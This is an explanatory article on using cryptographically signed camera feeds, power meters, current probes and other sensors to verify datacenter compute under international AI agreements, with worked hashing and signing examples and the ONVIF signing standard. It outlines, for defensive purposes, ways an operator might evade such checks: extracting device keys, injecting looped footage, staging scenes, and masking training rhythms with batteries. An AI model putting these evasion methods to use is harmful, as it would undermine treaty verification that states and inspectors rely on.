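# Cryptographically signed camera feeds as a method of verifying datacenter activity

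## What is a signed camera feed meant to prove, and to whom?

A cryptographically signed camera feed is video that the camera itself digitally signs, so that a later viewer can detect any change made after signing. People in AI governance are interested in such feeds because outsiders want to check what a company or state says about activity in its datacenters without taking its word for it. The party that runs the datacenter and makes the claims is the operator (technical papers call it the "prover"). The party that checks them is the verifier, which may be a rival state, an international body or an auditor.

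Suppose two rival states agree to limit AI training, the computing work that builds an AI system. One of them declares a hall with 200 racks of AI chips. Inspectors from the other state count the racks on 1 March and again on 1 June. The declaring state has to show that nobody added or removed racks between the two visits. Added racks would be computing power unaccounted for under the agreement, and removed racks could be running in an undeclared building. Computing power is a natural thing to monitor because frontier AI depends on it, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists it among the most promising areas for verification.

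Video from a datacenter's existing security cameras proves very little to an outsider, because the operator owns the cameras, the network that carries the video and the archive that stores it. Staff could cut out the night a truck came, or replace it with footage from a quiet day. The replacement would be easy to pass off, since a hall of racks looks much the same from one day to the next. An honest operator that moved nothing may also be unable to prove it, because its real recording looks exactly like a good fake.

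When a camera signs its feed, the operator can still carry and store the video but can't alter it unnoticed, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the network or the archive. Most of the difficulty is in establishing whether the camera and the scene in front of it can be trusted.

### The hall and its equipment

The chips are accelerators, processors such as Nvidia's H100 that do large amounts of arithmetic for AI. Several accelerators sit in a server, a computer in a metal case. A rack is a cabinet about as tall as a person that holds a stack of servers, and racks stand in rows in a hall. A pod is a group of servers or racks whose accelerators share very fast network links so they can work on one job together. Almost all the electricity that the chips draw turns into heat, so a hall needs power lines and cooling in proportion to its chips.

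A verifier needs to consider the network links between chips as well as the chips themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), describes pods of, for example, 128 chips with fast links inside and very slow links to everything outside. The slow links can carry the text that a model reads and writes but not gradients, the corrections that chips exchange during training, so such a pod could serve users but could not usefully join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest physical inspections and security cameras to make sure that no one plugs in an extra cable.

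A single hall is a small part of the whole site. Lockwood's *AI datacenters* lists a 1,200-acre site at New Carlisle, Indiana, with 30 datacenters and 2.2 gigawatts of power. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, is building it for the AI developer Anthropic.

### Hashes, signatures and keys

A computer stores a picture as a long list of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each pixel. A hash function turns this list into one short number of fixed length, called a hash. The same list always gives the same hash, and with a good hash function, nobody can in practice find a different list that gives the same hash.

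Take a frame of only four pixels, with brightness 12, 200, 45 and 90, and a toy hash that multiplies each value by its position and adds up the results:

12×1 + 200×2 + 45×3 + 90×4 = 907

Someone now brightens the third pixel by a single step, from 45 to 46. The sum becomes 910. (The toy is far too weak for real use, since the values 14, 199, 45 and 90 also give 907. For a real function such as SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long, nobody has published a way to find such a pair.)

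The hash alone would not expose tampering, because whoever alters the frame can also compute a new hash. So the camera also holds a pair of keys. The secret key, or device key, is a large number that should never leave the camera. The public key is a second number, mathematically related to the first, which anyone may have. The camera computes a signature from the hash and the device key. A verifier can use the public key to check whether a signature fits a given hash, but not to make a new signature. In the example, the camera signed the hash 907. The verifier computes 910 from the altered frame, so the check fails. The forger would need the device key to make a valid signature for 910.

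A failed check shows that the data differ from what the camera signed, but not which pixel changed or whether the cause was a forger or a faulty disk.

The verifier must also know that the public key belongs to the camera in the hall. A certificate provides this assurance through a short statement, such as "this public key belongs to camera 17", signed by someone the verifier already trusts, perhaps the inspectorate that installed the camera. In attestation, the device itself signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running. In a short conference talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) gave the example of chips that prove to outsiders that they are real Nvidia chips with the latest security updates. In principle, a camera could attest in the same way that it runs the software both sides agreed on.

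### From a valid signature to a claim about the racks

Suppose that the check succeeds for every frame from 1 March to 1 June. To conclude that the racks stayed where they were, the verifier needs five statements to be true:

1. The signature is valid.
2. Only this camera used the key.
3. The camera recorded what reached its lens.
4. The scene was the declared hall.
5. The scene bears on the claim.

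Cryptography can establish that a signature is valid, but it only partly shows that no one else used the key. A certificate ties the key to a device, and a well-designed chip never releases the key, but any computer that has the key can sign with it. If the operator's engineers extract the device key, they can sign invented frames outside the camera and every check will succeed. Scher and Thiergart describe the same weakness in an AI chip that uses a private key to prove where it is. Another chip with the extracted key can pose as the original and so falsify the original's location.

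Whether the camera recorded what reached its lens is a question about hardware. The capture path between the scene and the signature consists of the lens, the image sensor, the internal wiring, and the processor and its software. In an attack called injection, an attacker feeds stored video into the wiring behind the sensor and obtains a genuine signature on a false picture. Attestation can expose altered software, but it does not by itself expose altered wiring.

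A working camera may also film the wrong thing. The operator might build a second hall that resembles the declared one and move the camera there, or put a picture in front of the lens. A signature does not prevent this, which is called staging, because the camera signs whatever it records. The operator might also replay old video, since a frame signed in March still passes the check in June. The verifier therefore needs freshness, an assurance that the data are new. Cryptography can help provide it if the verifier sends the camera an unpredictable number, which the camera must include in what it signs next.

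Even authentic, recent pictures of the right hall can fail to show what a verifier needs to know. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's task into confirming that the declared uses of computing power obey the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known datacenters or hidden ones. Ninety-two days of footage of motionless racks is good evidence that nobody moved them, but they may have run a forbidden training job the whole time, and there may be a second hall somewhere else.

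The argument depends on all five statements, so better cryptography can strengthen it only up to a point. If a verifier is 99.9 per cent sure of the signature and 90 per cent sure of each of the other four statements, given the ones before it, then its confidence in the whole argument is 0.999 × 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. A perfect signature scheme would raise this by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The figures are invented, but the conclusion does not depend on them. Once the signature is sound, effort should go into the camera, its surroundings and the choice of what to film.

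One advantage of a signature is that anyone with the public key can check it. The verifier can therefore show the same frames to its allies or to an international body without asking them to take its word that the video arrived in this form. They do have to trust that the verifier never held the device's private key, because a verifier with that key could sign fake footage of a violation, just as an operator with the key could sign fake footage to hide one.

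### Why the checks can be imperfect

Signed camera feeds may never be secure enough against a determined state with full access to the building, but much depends on what that state is willing to risk. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper, Cankaya assumes a covert adversary, a party that will cheat only if it expects to stay undetected. The idea comes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* also assumes that the operator agrees to monitoring but exploits any gap that doesn't carry a high risk of detection.

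Such a party stays honest as long as

*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of being caught and *G* the gain from cheating. If a secret training run is worth 10 to a state, in whatever unit, and exposure would cost it 100, then any chance of detection above one in ten is enough. If the run is worth 60, the chance must exceed six in ten. The gain is the uncomfortable term here. Scher and Thiergart assume that states might spend billions of dollars on AI projects, and perhaps billions more on defeating the verification, which they would do only for a very large prize.

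The more often an operator cheats, the more likely the verifier is to catch it. Cankaya points out that a covert adversary, unlike an ordinary attacker, can't fail and try again, because it loses the first time it is detected. If an operator removes 30 racks one by one and each removal has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered, the chance that all 30 go unnoticed is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent.

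That calculation assumes the removals are independent, which may well not be true with cameras. Someone who has learned to inject looped footage of an empty aisle can move all 30 racks while it plays, so the verifier effectively has only one chance to catch them, by noticing the loop. Cankaya concedes that attackers can rehearse in secret on replicas of the equipment and use only the attacks that have proved reliable. He proposes layering several different detection methods, so that an attacker must defeat all of them at once on every attempt.

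There is trouble on the cost side as well. A hash that fails to match may come from an attempt to cheat, but also from a cosmic ray that flipped one bit or from checking software that mishandled an unusual case. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If the operator can always blame a malfunction, being caught costs it little. If the verifier treats each malfunction as a breach, false alarms will destroy the agreement. One way to write this into the condition is to add a factor *a*, the chance that other parties accept a detected anomaly as proof of cheating:

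*p* × *a* × *C* > *G*

Suppose a party would gain 10 by cheating and lose 100 if caught. A 30 per cent chance of detection deters it comfortably as long as everyone believes the evidence, because the expected loss is 30. If they believe it only a quarter of the time, the expected loss falls to 7.5 and cheating becomes worthwhile. Cankaya therefore wants tests before deployment, to learn what typical false alarms look like, and a procedure that both sides agree on in advance, in which they disclose more and more until they can attribute the event to error or malice. Cameras would surely need something similar, since over years of operation some of them will drop frames or lose power for innocent reasons.

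### Who has proposed cameras, and for what

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. One was datacenter inspections, in which inspectors would compare chip identifiers with the declared inventory, read the chips' activity logs and look for tampering. For continuous monitoring, they proposed keeping inspectors at the site at all times. Two other methods would use mechanisms in the chips to monitor them between visits. One would track each chip's location automatically, and the other would send a notification if someone used a chip for an unauthorised purpose. Both depend on an agreement about how manufacturers build the chips. As a precedent for detailed hardware inspections, they cited the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals on nuclear material, which show a visiting inspector whether anyone has tampered with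 them. They expected cheating operators to hide hardware and falsify logs. A camera could help reveal hidden hardware, at least where someone has to carry it through a door.

In Scher and Thiergart's low-technology scheme, states declare their datacenters and the chips in them, and inspectors confirm that a random sample of the chips is there. If visits are too rare to catch chips that are removed and later returned, security cameras monitor the chips and perimeter controls cover the exits. Scher and Thiergart think existing fences and cameras would probably be enough for the perimeter if both sides can monitor them jointly, and they rate this as highly feasible in under two years. Inside the halls, the operator could give inspectors access to its own cameras, but they think it more likely that inspectors would install theirs. The cameras inside should point at the chips to confirm that nobody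 adds, removes or modifies them, or changes the limits on the links between pods.

Aarne proposed that a datacenter's operator, or one of its customers, should be able to prove facts about the site to third parties, including regulators, by combining attestation from the chips with tamper-evident security cameras and verifiable controls on who may enter. He also saw commercial reasons for this, since customers would trust such a site more. His main complaint was the lack of precise standards. He argued that much of the technology exists in pieces, but that governments cannot mandate it or make agreements about it until such standards specify what it is.

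Cameras are less central in other designs. Baker and colleagues build verification from six layers: security features in the chips, network taps (devices that copy the traffic on a cable so that someone can check it), analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Cameras are not a separate layer, but they could help guard the small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, or the tamper-proof enclosures around servers, that some of the layers call for. *If Anyone Builds It* includes "tamper-proof cameras" in Article VII of a draft treaty as a possible method of continuous on-site verification, alongside inspectors and measurements of power, heat and network traffic.

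The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040 and install monitoring devices in each other's facilities. In their summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox relay a request to engineers for verification devices, kits that restrict existing hardware to inference, and auditing tools that preserve privacy. Cameras might count as verification devices, although the request doesn't mention them.

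Cankaya's design is the most instructive for signed feeds because it uses both signatures and cameras, for different purposes. Network taps record what passes in and out of the servers and send the verifier signed hashes of it. These hashes serve as commitments, which bind the operator to data it may have to disclose later without revealing that data now. Cameras, along with other sensors and possibly guards, are part of the site's physical protection and help ensure that nobody replaces a tap or runs a cable around it. Cankaya considers seals, cameras and hardware signing keys useful layers but would not rely on any one of them alone. He also doubts that full assurance against tampering by a highly capable state can be achieved soon, if at all, so "tamper-proof" in a treaty text seems to describe a goal more than a standard that equipment can meet.

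The cameras in these proposals are mostly "tamper-evident" or "jointly monitored", and neither term means that the video is signed. Inspectors can tell if someone has opened a tamper-evident camera, but if it sends unsigned video over the operator's network, the operator can doctor the recording without opening the camera. Joint monitoring determines who may watch, but two governments watching the same screen can both see a false picture. A signed feed protects the recording on its way from the camera to the viewer, but it does not protect against someone altering the camera's wiring. For the 200 racks, the verifier would want both signed video and a tamper-evident camera, because an operator that cannot alter the recording has every reason to tamper with the camera instead.

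## What can cameras and other sensors show about a datacenter's activity?

Suppose the verifier has signed video from tamper-evident cameras in the hall with 200 racks, and nobody has interfered with the cameras or recordings. The verifier can then check some claims about the hall directly by watching the video. The video gives only indirect support for other claims, and no support for some of the most important ones.

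### Which claims leave something to see

Video directly supports claims about people and large objects. It can show whether a rack is still in place or someone wheeled it out, that a door opened, that a technician moved a cable, that two people came in at 02:10, or that nobody touched a seal or a monitoring device. One clear frame of an empty space is enough to prove that a rack has gone, but proving that nobody touched a seal takes continuous footage of the whole period, since a technician might need only ten minutes to swap a server. An honest operator mostly wants to prove that things did not happen, so it has good reason to keep the cameras running.

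Cameras can provide indirect evidence that a hall is shut down, such as dark indicator lights and still fans. But an operator could disconnect the lights, and some servers use liquid cooling and few fans. Scher and Thiergart suggest a better arrangement, in which the operator unplugs particular chips or servers and cameras or inspectors confirm it. AI chips can't run without racks, cooling and network equipment, so the operator could even stack them all on a table. A camera would then need to show only where the chips are, not whether they are running. The drawback for the operator is that it can't quickly put the chips back to work.

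Cameras cannot show which model is running in the hall, what the work is for, or whether it is training or inference (using a finished model, for example to answer users' questions). A server that helps children with homework looks the same as one that trains a forbidden model. MIRI lists several claims that analyzing network traffic might establish: only approved models are in use, nobody is running unreported training, nobody is using the approved models for forbidden purposes, and safety tests are run on the real model and not a decoy. None of these can be seen, so better cameras would not help.

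### How much detail a camera captures

Even for visible things, the verifier has to ask how finely the camera sees them. Take a camera whose image is 3,840 pixels wide, the common "4K" format, and point it at six metres of racks:

3,840 pixels ÷ 6 metres = 640 pixels per metre

A rack 60 centimetres wide spans 384 pixels, so anyone can see whether it is there. A label two centimetres wide spans about 13 pixels, so a 12-character serial number printed across it would be unreadable, with about one pixel per character.

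If a character needs about ten pixels to be legible, the label needs 120 pixels, or 6,000 pixels per metre. At that resolution, the camera can cover only 64 centimetres, roughly the width of one rack. The 200 racks are 120 metres wide in total, so the number of cameras the hall needs depends on how much detail they must capture.

| Width of rack front in view | Pixels per metre | Pixels across a 2 cm label | Cameras for 120 m |
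|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 640 | 13 | 20 |
| 3 m | 1,280 | 26 | 40 |
| 0.64 m | 6,000 | 120 | 188 |

Most cables are at the back of the racks, and watching both the front and back doubles these numbers. The figures also hold only if the camera faces the racks squarely, which is hard to arrange in a narrow aisle. From 1.2 metres away, a lens would need a viewing angle of about 136 degrees to cover six metres. An installer would probably mount the camera high and aim it along the aisle instead. The far racks would then appear smaller and at a slant, with fewer pixels per metre than calculated.

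A closed rack is a harder limit, because a camera can't see behind the door at any resolution. If each rack holds eight servers with eight accelerators each, the hall's 200 racks contain 12,800 accelerators, but the cameras see only the doors. Someone could take two accelerators from every rack, 400 in all, and the hall would look the same afterwards. The verifier's evidence would be the video of that person opening 200 doors.

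### Blind spots and repairs

People also block the view. A technician half a metre wide, standing midway between the camera and a rack front 1.2 metres away, hides about a metre of the rack front. A second camera on the other side of the technician may show part of the hidden area, but not the small space between the technician's hands and an open server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends placing every camera in view of at least one other, so that anyone who obstructs or tampers with a camera appears on a second recording.

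Routine repairs give staff a legitimate reason to open racks. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, a hall with 12,800 accelerators would need about 58 replacements a year, or 14 or 15 in the 92 days between the inspectors' visits. Staff also change disks, power supplies and cables. The verifier therefore can't treat each opened door as a violation, even though someone could exchange a chip or attach something new whenever a rack is open.

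To make repairs easier to film, the operator could announce each one and carry it out at a bench, under a camera close enough to capture the serial numbers of the old and new parts. The aisle cameras would then only have to show that the technician took the server straight to the bench and back. This would slow the work somewhat, but at one accelerator a week the burden seems small.

A camera shows only the space in front of it, so it can't rule out hidden rooms. A neighbouring room could hold more racks, connected to the declared ones by cables under the floor. Cameras at the entrances can show that nobody has brought in a rack since they were installed, but they can't show racks that were already there. To check for those, inspectors have to walk through the building with a floor plan.

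### Opening the cases

Somebody has to open a server to learn what is inside it. Avellar and Grunewald describe video walkthroughs for checking exported chips, in which a remote auditor directs datacenter staff carrying a camera. The auditor can ask them to go to a particular rack, open a server or show a random sample of chips by serial number. Inspectors who visit in person would take photographs that record the time and place, and upload them with the inventory records to a government database.

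Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of on-site inspections as high, and that of fixed-camera inspections and video walkthroughs as medium, because video is easier to stage or fake. Serial numbers read from video can also be forged. American prosecutors alleged in 2026 that smugglers had put copied labels on dummy servers to fool inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald treat a serial number check as a screening step and would confirm the result by having the powered-on chip identify itself cryptographically. Video can complement this attestation by showing which rack the chip is in, which the chip cannot prove.

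Commercial datacenters already submit to some outside scrutiny of how they set up their servers. Apple runs AI requests from its customers' devices on a service called Private Cloud Compute. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets a requirement that it must be possible to constrain and analyse every component on which the service's security critically depends. Apple (2026) also issued a SOC 3 report, the public version of an auditor's examination of a company's controls, for the year to 30 April 2026. It covers the system Apple uses to prepare these servers for service. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an extension of the service to Google's datacenters, where Apple must still meet its commitments.

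This is a useful precedent for letting outsiders examine how servers enter service, but an audit of controls gives a rival state much less information than a photograph of each machine. The audited company normally hires the auditor, and the published result concerns a procedure, so readers can't use it to check a particular server. A treaty could go further and have both sides photograph each open server before they close and seal it. Inspectors could later open a random sample and compare the circuit boards with the photographs. They could find an added component this way if it is visible and the earlier photograph is sharp enough.

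### Why cameras suit guard duty

An inspector who opens a server learns what is in it on that day. If camera footage shows that nobody has opened the server since, the finding still holds weeks later. The camera only needs to view the seal or the door, not the chips. This is the main reason proposals use cameras to guard chips and monitoring devices, and rely on other evidence about the computing itself.

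*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers a hypothetical agreement that requires AI chips to have certain design features. The verifier would check that few advanced chips are in use at undeclared sites and that few of those at declared sites lack the features. A camera in a datacenter hall can show that the chips an inspector tested in March are still in the same unopened servers in June, but it can't show whether a chip has the required features.

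The same reasoning applies to safeguards that a state could defeat by physically tampering with the hardware. Scher and Thiergart discuss licences that a chip needs to keep working and that a regulator periodically renews. They think such licences on current chips are very unlikely to withstand a state with physical access, but they expect that adding security cameras or other tamper detection may make them effective. A camera would reveal an attempt to open the chip and remove the limits that the licence software imposes.

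Equipment that measures or checks the computing has the same weakness, so Cankaya relies on the site's physical security to protect his network taps. That protection removes the need to examine the insides of the monitoring devices' chips in depth. In one of the schemes that Baker and colleagues describe, physically secured chips check samples of the declared work while sensors estimate the datacenter's total computing. The estimate is worthless if the operator can run some of its accelerators from a cable that bypasses the sensor. A camera can reveal such a cable, though it can't measure what flows through it.

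A handful of cameras could watch every power meter and cable entry in a hall in close detail, whereas nearly 200 would be needed to read the labels on the rack fronts alone. A cabinet that holds a power meter may be a metre wide. The same camera has 3,840 pixels across that metre, so a two-centimetre seal spans 77 of them, which may be enough to show a tear or a shifted edge.

### Power, heat, sound and doors

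Other sensors can sign their readings just as a camera signs its video, and they produce far less data. A power meter that takes 20 four-byte readings a second produces about seven megabytes a day.

The simplest case is a door contact, a switch that registers when a door opens. It records the time but not who opened the door or what they carried, which the video can show. The verifier can also check the two records against each other. If the contact registers an opening at 02:10 and the video shows a closed door, one of them is wrong, and the verifier knows which door and time to investigate.

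Power measurements give more information about activity. Scher and Thiergart propose power accounting, which compares a datacenter's actual power draw with the draw expected from its declared chips. They estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 12,800 accelerators in the example should draw about 16.6 megawatts when fully busy. If the meter shows 20 megawatts, the extra 3.4 could run about 2,600 more accelerators, perhaps in a room that no camera covers. The method is harder to apply if the building mixes old chips with new ones or AI chips with ordinary computers. It also misses a hidden room that has its own generator. And if the declared chips are only partly busy, hidden ones can use the spare power without raising the total above 16.6 megawatts.

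A power meter is better than a camera for verifying that a hall is shut down, because a hall of accelerators needs a lot of power to compute. The verifier must still know that every supply line is metered and that there are no batteries or generators behind the meters.

Temperature sensors offer a second estimate of a hall's power use. If water carries away 16.6 megawatts of heat and warms by ten degrees Celsius, about 400 litres must flow through the hall each second. An operator that falsified the electricity reading would also have to falsify the water's flow or temperature to match. Water and metal warm up slowly, so temperature can show that a hall is busy but not what happens from one second to the next. Microphones can pick up fans speeding up or a pump stopping, but the noise of many servers blends together, and the operator will worry about them recording conversations.

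*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in 2025, says that power draw, heat and network bandwidth measured from a datacenter's perimeter can give "some clues". According to its commentary, reasonable assurance would probably require closer monitoring, on site or in the chips themselves. Coarse measurements have an advantage, however, because a noisy picture of a datacenter's activity leaks fewer commercial secrets, as noted in FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a May 2026 meeting of verification researchers.

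Accelerators' built-in sensors can also identify training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), a classifier that read a chip's activity counters once a second recognised training with 98.2 per cent accuracy. This result holds only if the readings are genuine, and an operator who controls the software can return false values. The paper therefore calls for a protected path from the counters, signatures with a key rooted in the hardware, unpredictable numbers to prevent replay, and attested monitoring software. A signed camera needs almost the same protections. A verifier can avoid relying on the operator's chips by using its own external sensor, but somebody then has to guard the sensor and its wiring.

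### Recognising training from one accelerator's current

An external sensor can pick up much more than total power consumption. The current in an accelerator's supply cable rises and falls very quickly, in patterns that depend on the work it is doing. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), researchers clamped a probe around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They recorded 17 AI models during inference and three kinds of training, along with 25 non-AI workloads. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that the probe could separate training from everything else with 97 per cent accuracy, and that this result held up against many but not all attempts to disguise the workload.

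A classifier that learns from examples of forbidden work may fail when that work is disguised in a new way. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) instead describes a model that learns only from permitted work. Kimpson used a Rogowski coil, a loop around the cable that responds to changes in the current, to record 23.4 hours of current from a GPU, the most common kind of accelerator, while it was idle, training or doing inference. Kimpson then fitted a one-class model to the idle and inference recordings. The model flags any signal outside the normal range it learned from those recordings, so it needs no examples of training or of ways to hide it.

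Kimpson tested the model on short windows of prohibited training, both undisguised and disguised by five evasion strategies, and it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of them. In a further test, the model monitored the GPU continuously as it switched between declared inference and hidden training, a tactic called time-sharing. The model detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

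These are strong results for one GPU. With 188 successes in 188 attempts, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.6 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence, if the episodes are independent), but even that would deter most operators. False alarms are the bigger worry for a hall. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours, separate monitors on 12,800 GPUs would produce about 1,450 false alarms an hour, though the single alarm observed is too little to establish the rate. A verifier could require several alarms in a row before acting, but that would slow detection and might let short episodes through.

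The method also depends on a reference recording that is complete and contains only permitted work. Kimpson found that when idle periods were missing from the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of declared idle time, which is too often to overlook. A corrupt recording can be harder to notice. If the operator secretly runs training while the verifier records "permitted" work, the model learns that training is normal. It can then miss hidden training later and raise no alarm on declared work, so the monitor appears to work perfectly.

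Cameras can show that the coil is on the right cable and that nobody has moved it since the reference recording, but they can't show what the GPU was computing during that recording. To address this, the verifier could supply the reference workload and control the machine while it runs. Alternatively, the recording could be made on an identical GPU in a place that both sides trust, if the signals from two GPUs are similar enough.

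### From one GPU to a whole hall

A single GPU is a poor model of a hall, for reasons that Kimpson and colleagues give in their earlier paper. When many GPUs train a model together, they compute for a moment, then pause to exchange results, and repeat this about once a second. Power falls by about 30 per cent in each pause. A GPU working alone has no such pause, and on a single Nvidia A100 the rhythm of training changed a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. A hall should therefore show the rhythm much more clearly. But a meter at the building's supply measures thousands of GPUs together, after power supplies and other equipment have smoothed the signal, so it may miss the fast detail that a coil picks up next to one GPU.

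The verifier could put a coil on every GPU, but Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the world already had a few million high-performance AI chips, and that producing sensors for them could take from many months to a couple of years. Kimpson and colleagues instead tried to recognise training from one meter for the whole facility. The rhythm of training drifts because each step lasts until the slowest GPU finishes, and the slowest GPU varies. They therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a signal as its frequency changes.

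In tests on simulated power data, the method detected at least 96 per cent of unconcealed training runs within five minutes, at a false-alarm rate of one per cent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. A meter that averages over a full second blurs out a cycle that repeats each second, so an ordinary billing meter would probably be useless.

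Kimpson and colleagues then simulated eight ways to hide the rhythm. Only one often defeated the detector: varying the amount of work in each training step very widely. In its strongest form, this hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute windows, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87 per cent of the runs. In an experiment with a small language model, it also took 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result. Nobody knows whether that figure holds for large models. A penalty of that size might deter a company, but a state that badly wants the model may accept it.

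A more basic limit is that the detector finds a regular rhythm, not training itself. Some permitted work, such as running a model over a large batch of documents, may have a similar rhythm and set off the alarm. An operator could also install batteries that charge during each pause and discharge during each burst, so that the meter records a steady load. Many datacenters may want such equipment anyway to protect the power grid. The verifier could move the meter between the batteries and the racks, or meter the batteries themselves. Cameras could then help show that no other storage has been added between the meter and the racks.

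In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to use power measurements to classify what chips are doing if a state were determined to cheat. The newer studies are more encouraging, but they rely on single GPUs and simulations. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many GPUs with an external meter, and they regard claims about what such a meter would detect as predictions until someone does this.

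## How does a camera sign its video, and how does the verifier check it?

Video is harder to sign than a power meter's readings because the camera processes the picture several times before it leaves the device. The example used here is one second of 4K video of a row of racks, filmed at 30 frames a second.

### From light to signature

Light from the racks falls on the image sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. The cells measure brightness but not colour, so each one sits under a red, green or blue filter. An image signal processor estimates the two missing colours at every pixel from the neighbouring pixels, then corrects the colours and reduces noise. A finished frame takes up about 25 megabytes at three bytes per pixel, so one second of video at 30 frames per second takes up about 750 megabytes.

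That is too much to store or send, so an encoder compresses it. The encoder keeps the first frame as a complete picture and stores the later ones as differences from other frames, which take up very little space when the racks don't move. At 4 megabits a second, the second of video shrinks to half a megabyte. A complete picture and the difference frames that depend on it form a group, which lasts one second in this example.

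The camera then hashes the compressed frames. The verifier receives exactly these bytes, so it can compute the same hash. The drawback is that recompressing the video later, for example to save disk space in an archive, breaks every signature, even if the picture looks unchanged.

Cameras usually sign groups of frames because a signature takes much longer to compute than a hash. In *TrustCAM*, Winkler and Rinner (2010) built a camera around a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a cheap security chip that stores keys and signs with them. Hashing a frame took less than 2 milliseconds, but a signature took about 850. Signing every frame would have cut the video to little more than one frame a second, so they combined the hashes of several frames and signed the result while the camera kept filming.

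For group number *i*, the camera computes

*h(i)* = H( *h(i−1)*, *F(i)*, *n(i)*, *t(i)*, *c(i)* )

*s(i)* = Sign( *h(i)* )

H is the hash function, *F(i)* the compressed frames, *n(i)* a counter that goes up by one with each group, and *t(i)* the time. The challenge *c(i)* is an unpredictable number that the verifier has just sent, and *s(i)* is the signature. Each hash includes the previous one, *h(i−1)*, so the groups form a hash chain.

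A toy hash shows what the link does. Multiply the first input by 1, the second by 2 and the third by 3, and add up the results. Leave out the time and the challenge, start the chain at 0, and let the numbers 40, 41 and 40 stand for the frames of three groups:

Group 1: 0×1 + 40×2 + 1×3 = 83

Group 2: 83×1 + 41×2 + 2×3 = 171

Group 3: 171×1 + 40×2 + 3×3 = 260

If someone deletes group 2, the verifier computes group 3's hash from 83 instead of 171 and gets 172. The camera signed 260, so the check fails. Groups 1 and 3 have different hashes even though they contain the same picture.

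The camera sends the half megabyte of video with the signature, counter, time, challenge and previous hash, which together add about 150 bytes.

### How the verifier checks it

The verifier has the camera's public key, and it remembers the hash, counter and time of the last group it accepted. For each new group, it takes these steps:

1. Confirm that the camera's certificate leads back to an authority it trusts, and that nobody has revoked the key.
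2. Compute the hash from the received frames, counter, time, challenge and previous hash.
3. Check the signature against this hash, and reject the group if it doesn't fit.
4. Compare the previous hash in the message with the stored one, and check that the counter has gone up by exactly one.
5. Check that the time is later than the last group's and within, say, two seconds of its own clock.
6. Check that the challenge is the one it sent for this group, and that the group arrived before a deadline.
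7. Store the new hash, counter and time.

If no valid group arrives before the deadline, the verifier raises an alarm.

The message includes the previous hash so that, if a network fault drops group 2, the verifier can still confirm that group 3 is genuine and detect that one group is missing. The fault removes one second of video, and the rest of the recording remains usable.

### The standard for surveillance cameras

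Much of this already exists in a draft standard from ONVIF, an industry body whose specifications let network cameras and video software from different makers work together. The camera maker Axis started an open-source project for signed surveillance video at the end of 2021, and ONVIF's *Media Signing Specification* (2026) describes a similar method. The specification was still a release candidate in 2026, and ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on* lists the final version as expected at the end of that year.

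An ONVIF camera first hashes the complete picture that opens a group, and then hashes each later frame together with it:

hash(*F*) = H( H(*I*), H(*F*) )

Here *I* is the opening picture and *F* is the later frame. The formula ties the two together because a difference frame can't be decoded without the picture it modifies. The camera lists all the hashes and hashes the list to get one hash for the whole group. It adds a counter, the start and end times, and the hash of the previous group's opening picture, then signs everything. It puts the result in the video stream as a metadata message, which ordinary players ignore.

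If the group's hash matches, every frame is intact. If it doesn't match, the verifier compares the frames with the list one by one to find which are missing or altered. The camera can leave out the list to save bandwidth, but then one lost frame makes the whole group fail. To guard against lost packets, the camera may send the signed message twice.

ONVIF recommends that the camera split any group longer than five seconds and sign the parts. If groups are so short that the signing chip can't keep up, the camera may sign only every third group, for instance, as long as that signature also covers the two before it. The last frames of a recording may have no signature, because the recording can stop before the camera signs them. Axis suggests that software either omit these frames or report them as unverified.

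ONVIF designed the standard for courts and insurers, and a treaty verifier would need to tighten it in several places. Anyone can remove the metadata messages, and the software then reports the video as "not signed". For the hall with 200 racks, the verifier would have to treat that result as a failed check. The hash also does not cover some of the set-up data that a player needs to decode the video, even though this data can affect the picture, according to the specification.

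The link between groups is also weaker than in the formula above, because it covers only the previous group's opening picture. A thief with the device key could rewrite an hour of old video, and the next group would still fit as long as the opening picture of the last group in that hour stayed the same. In a full chain, the thief would also have to re-sign every later group, and a verifier that had kept even one later hash would notice. With an ONVIF camera, the verifier can get the same protection by keeping the signed message for every group as it arrives.

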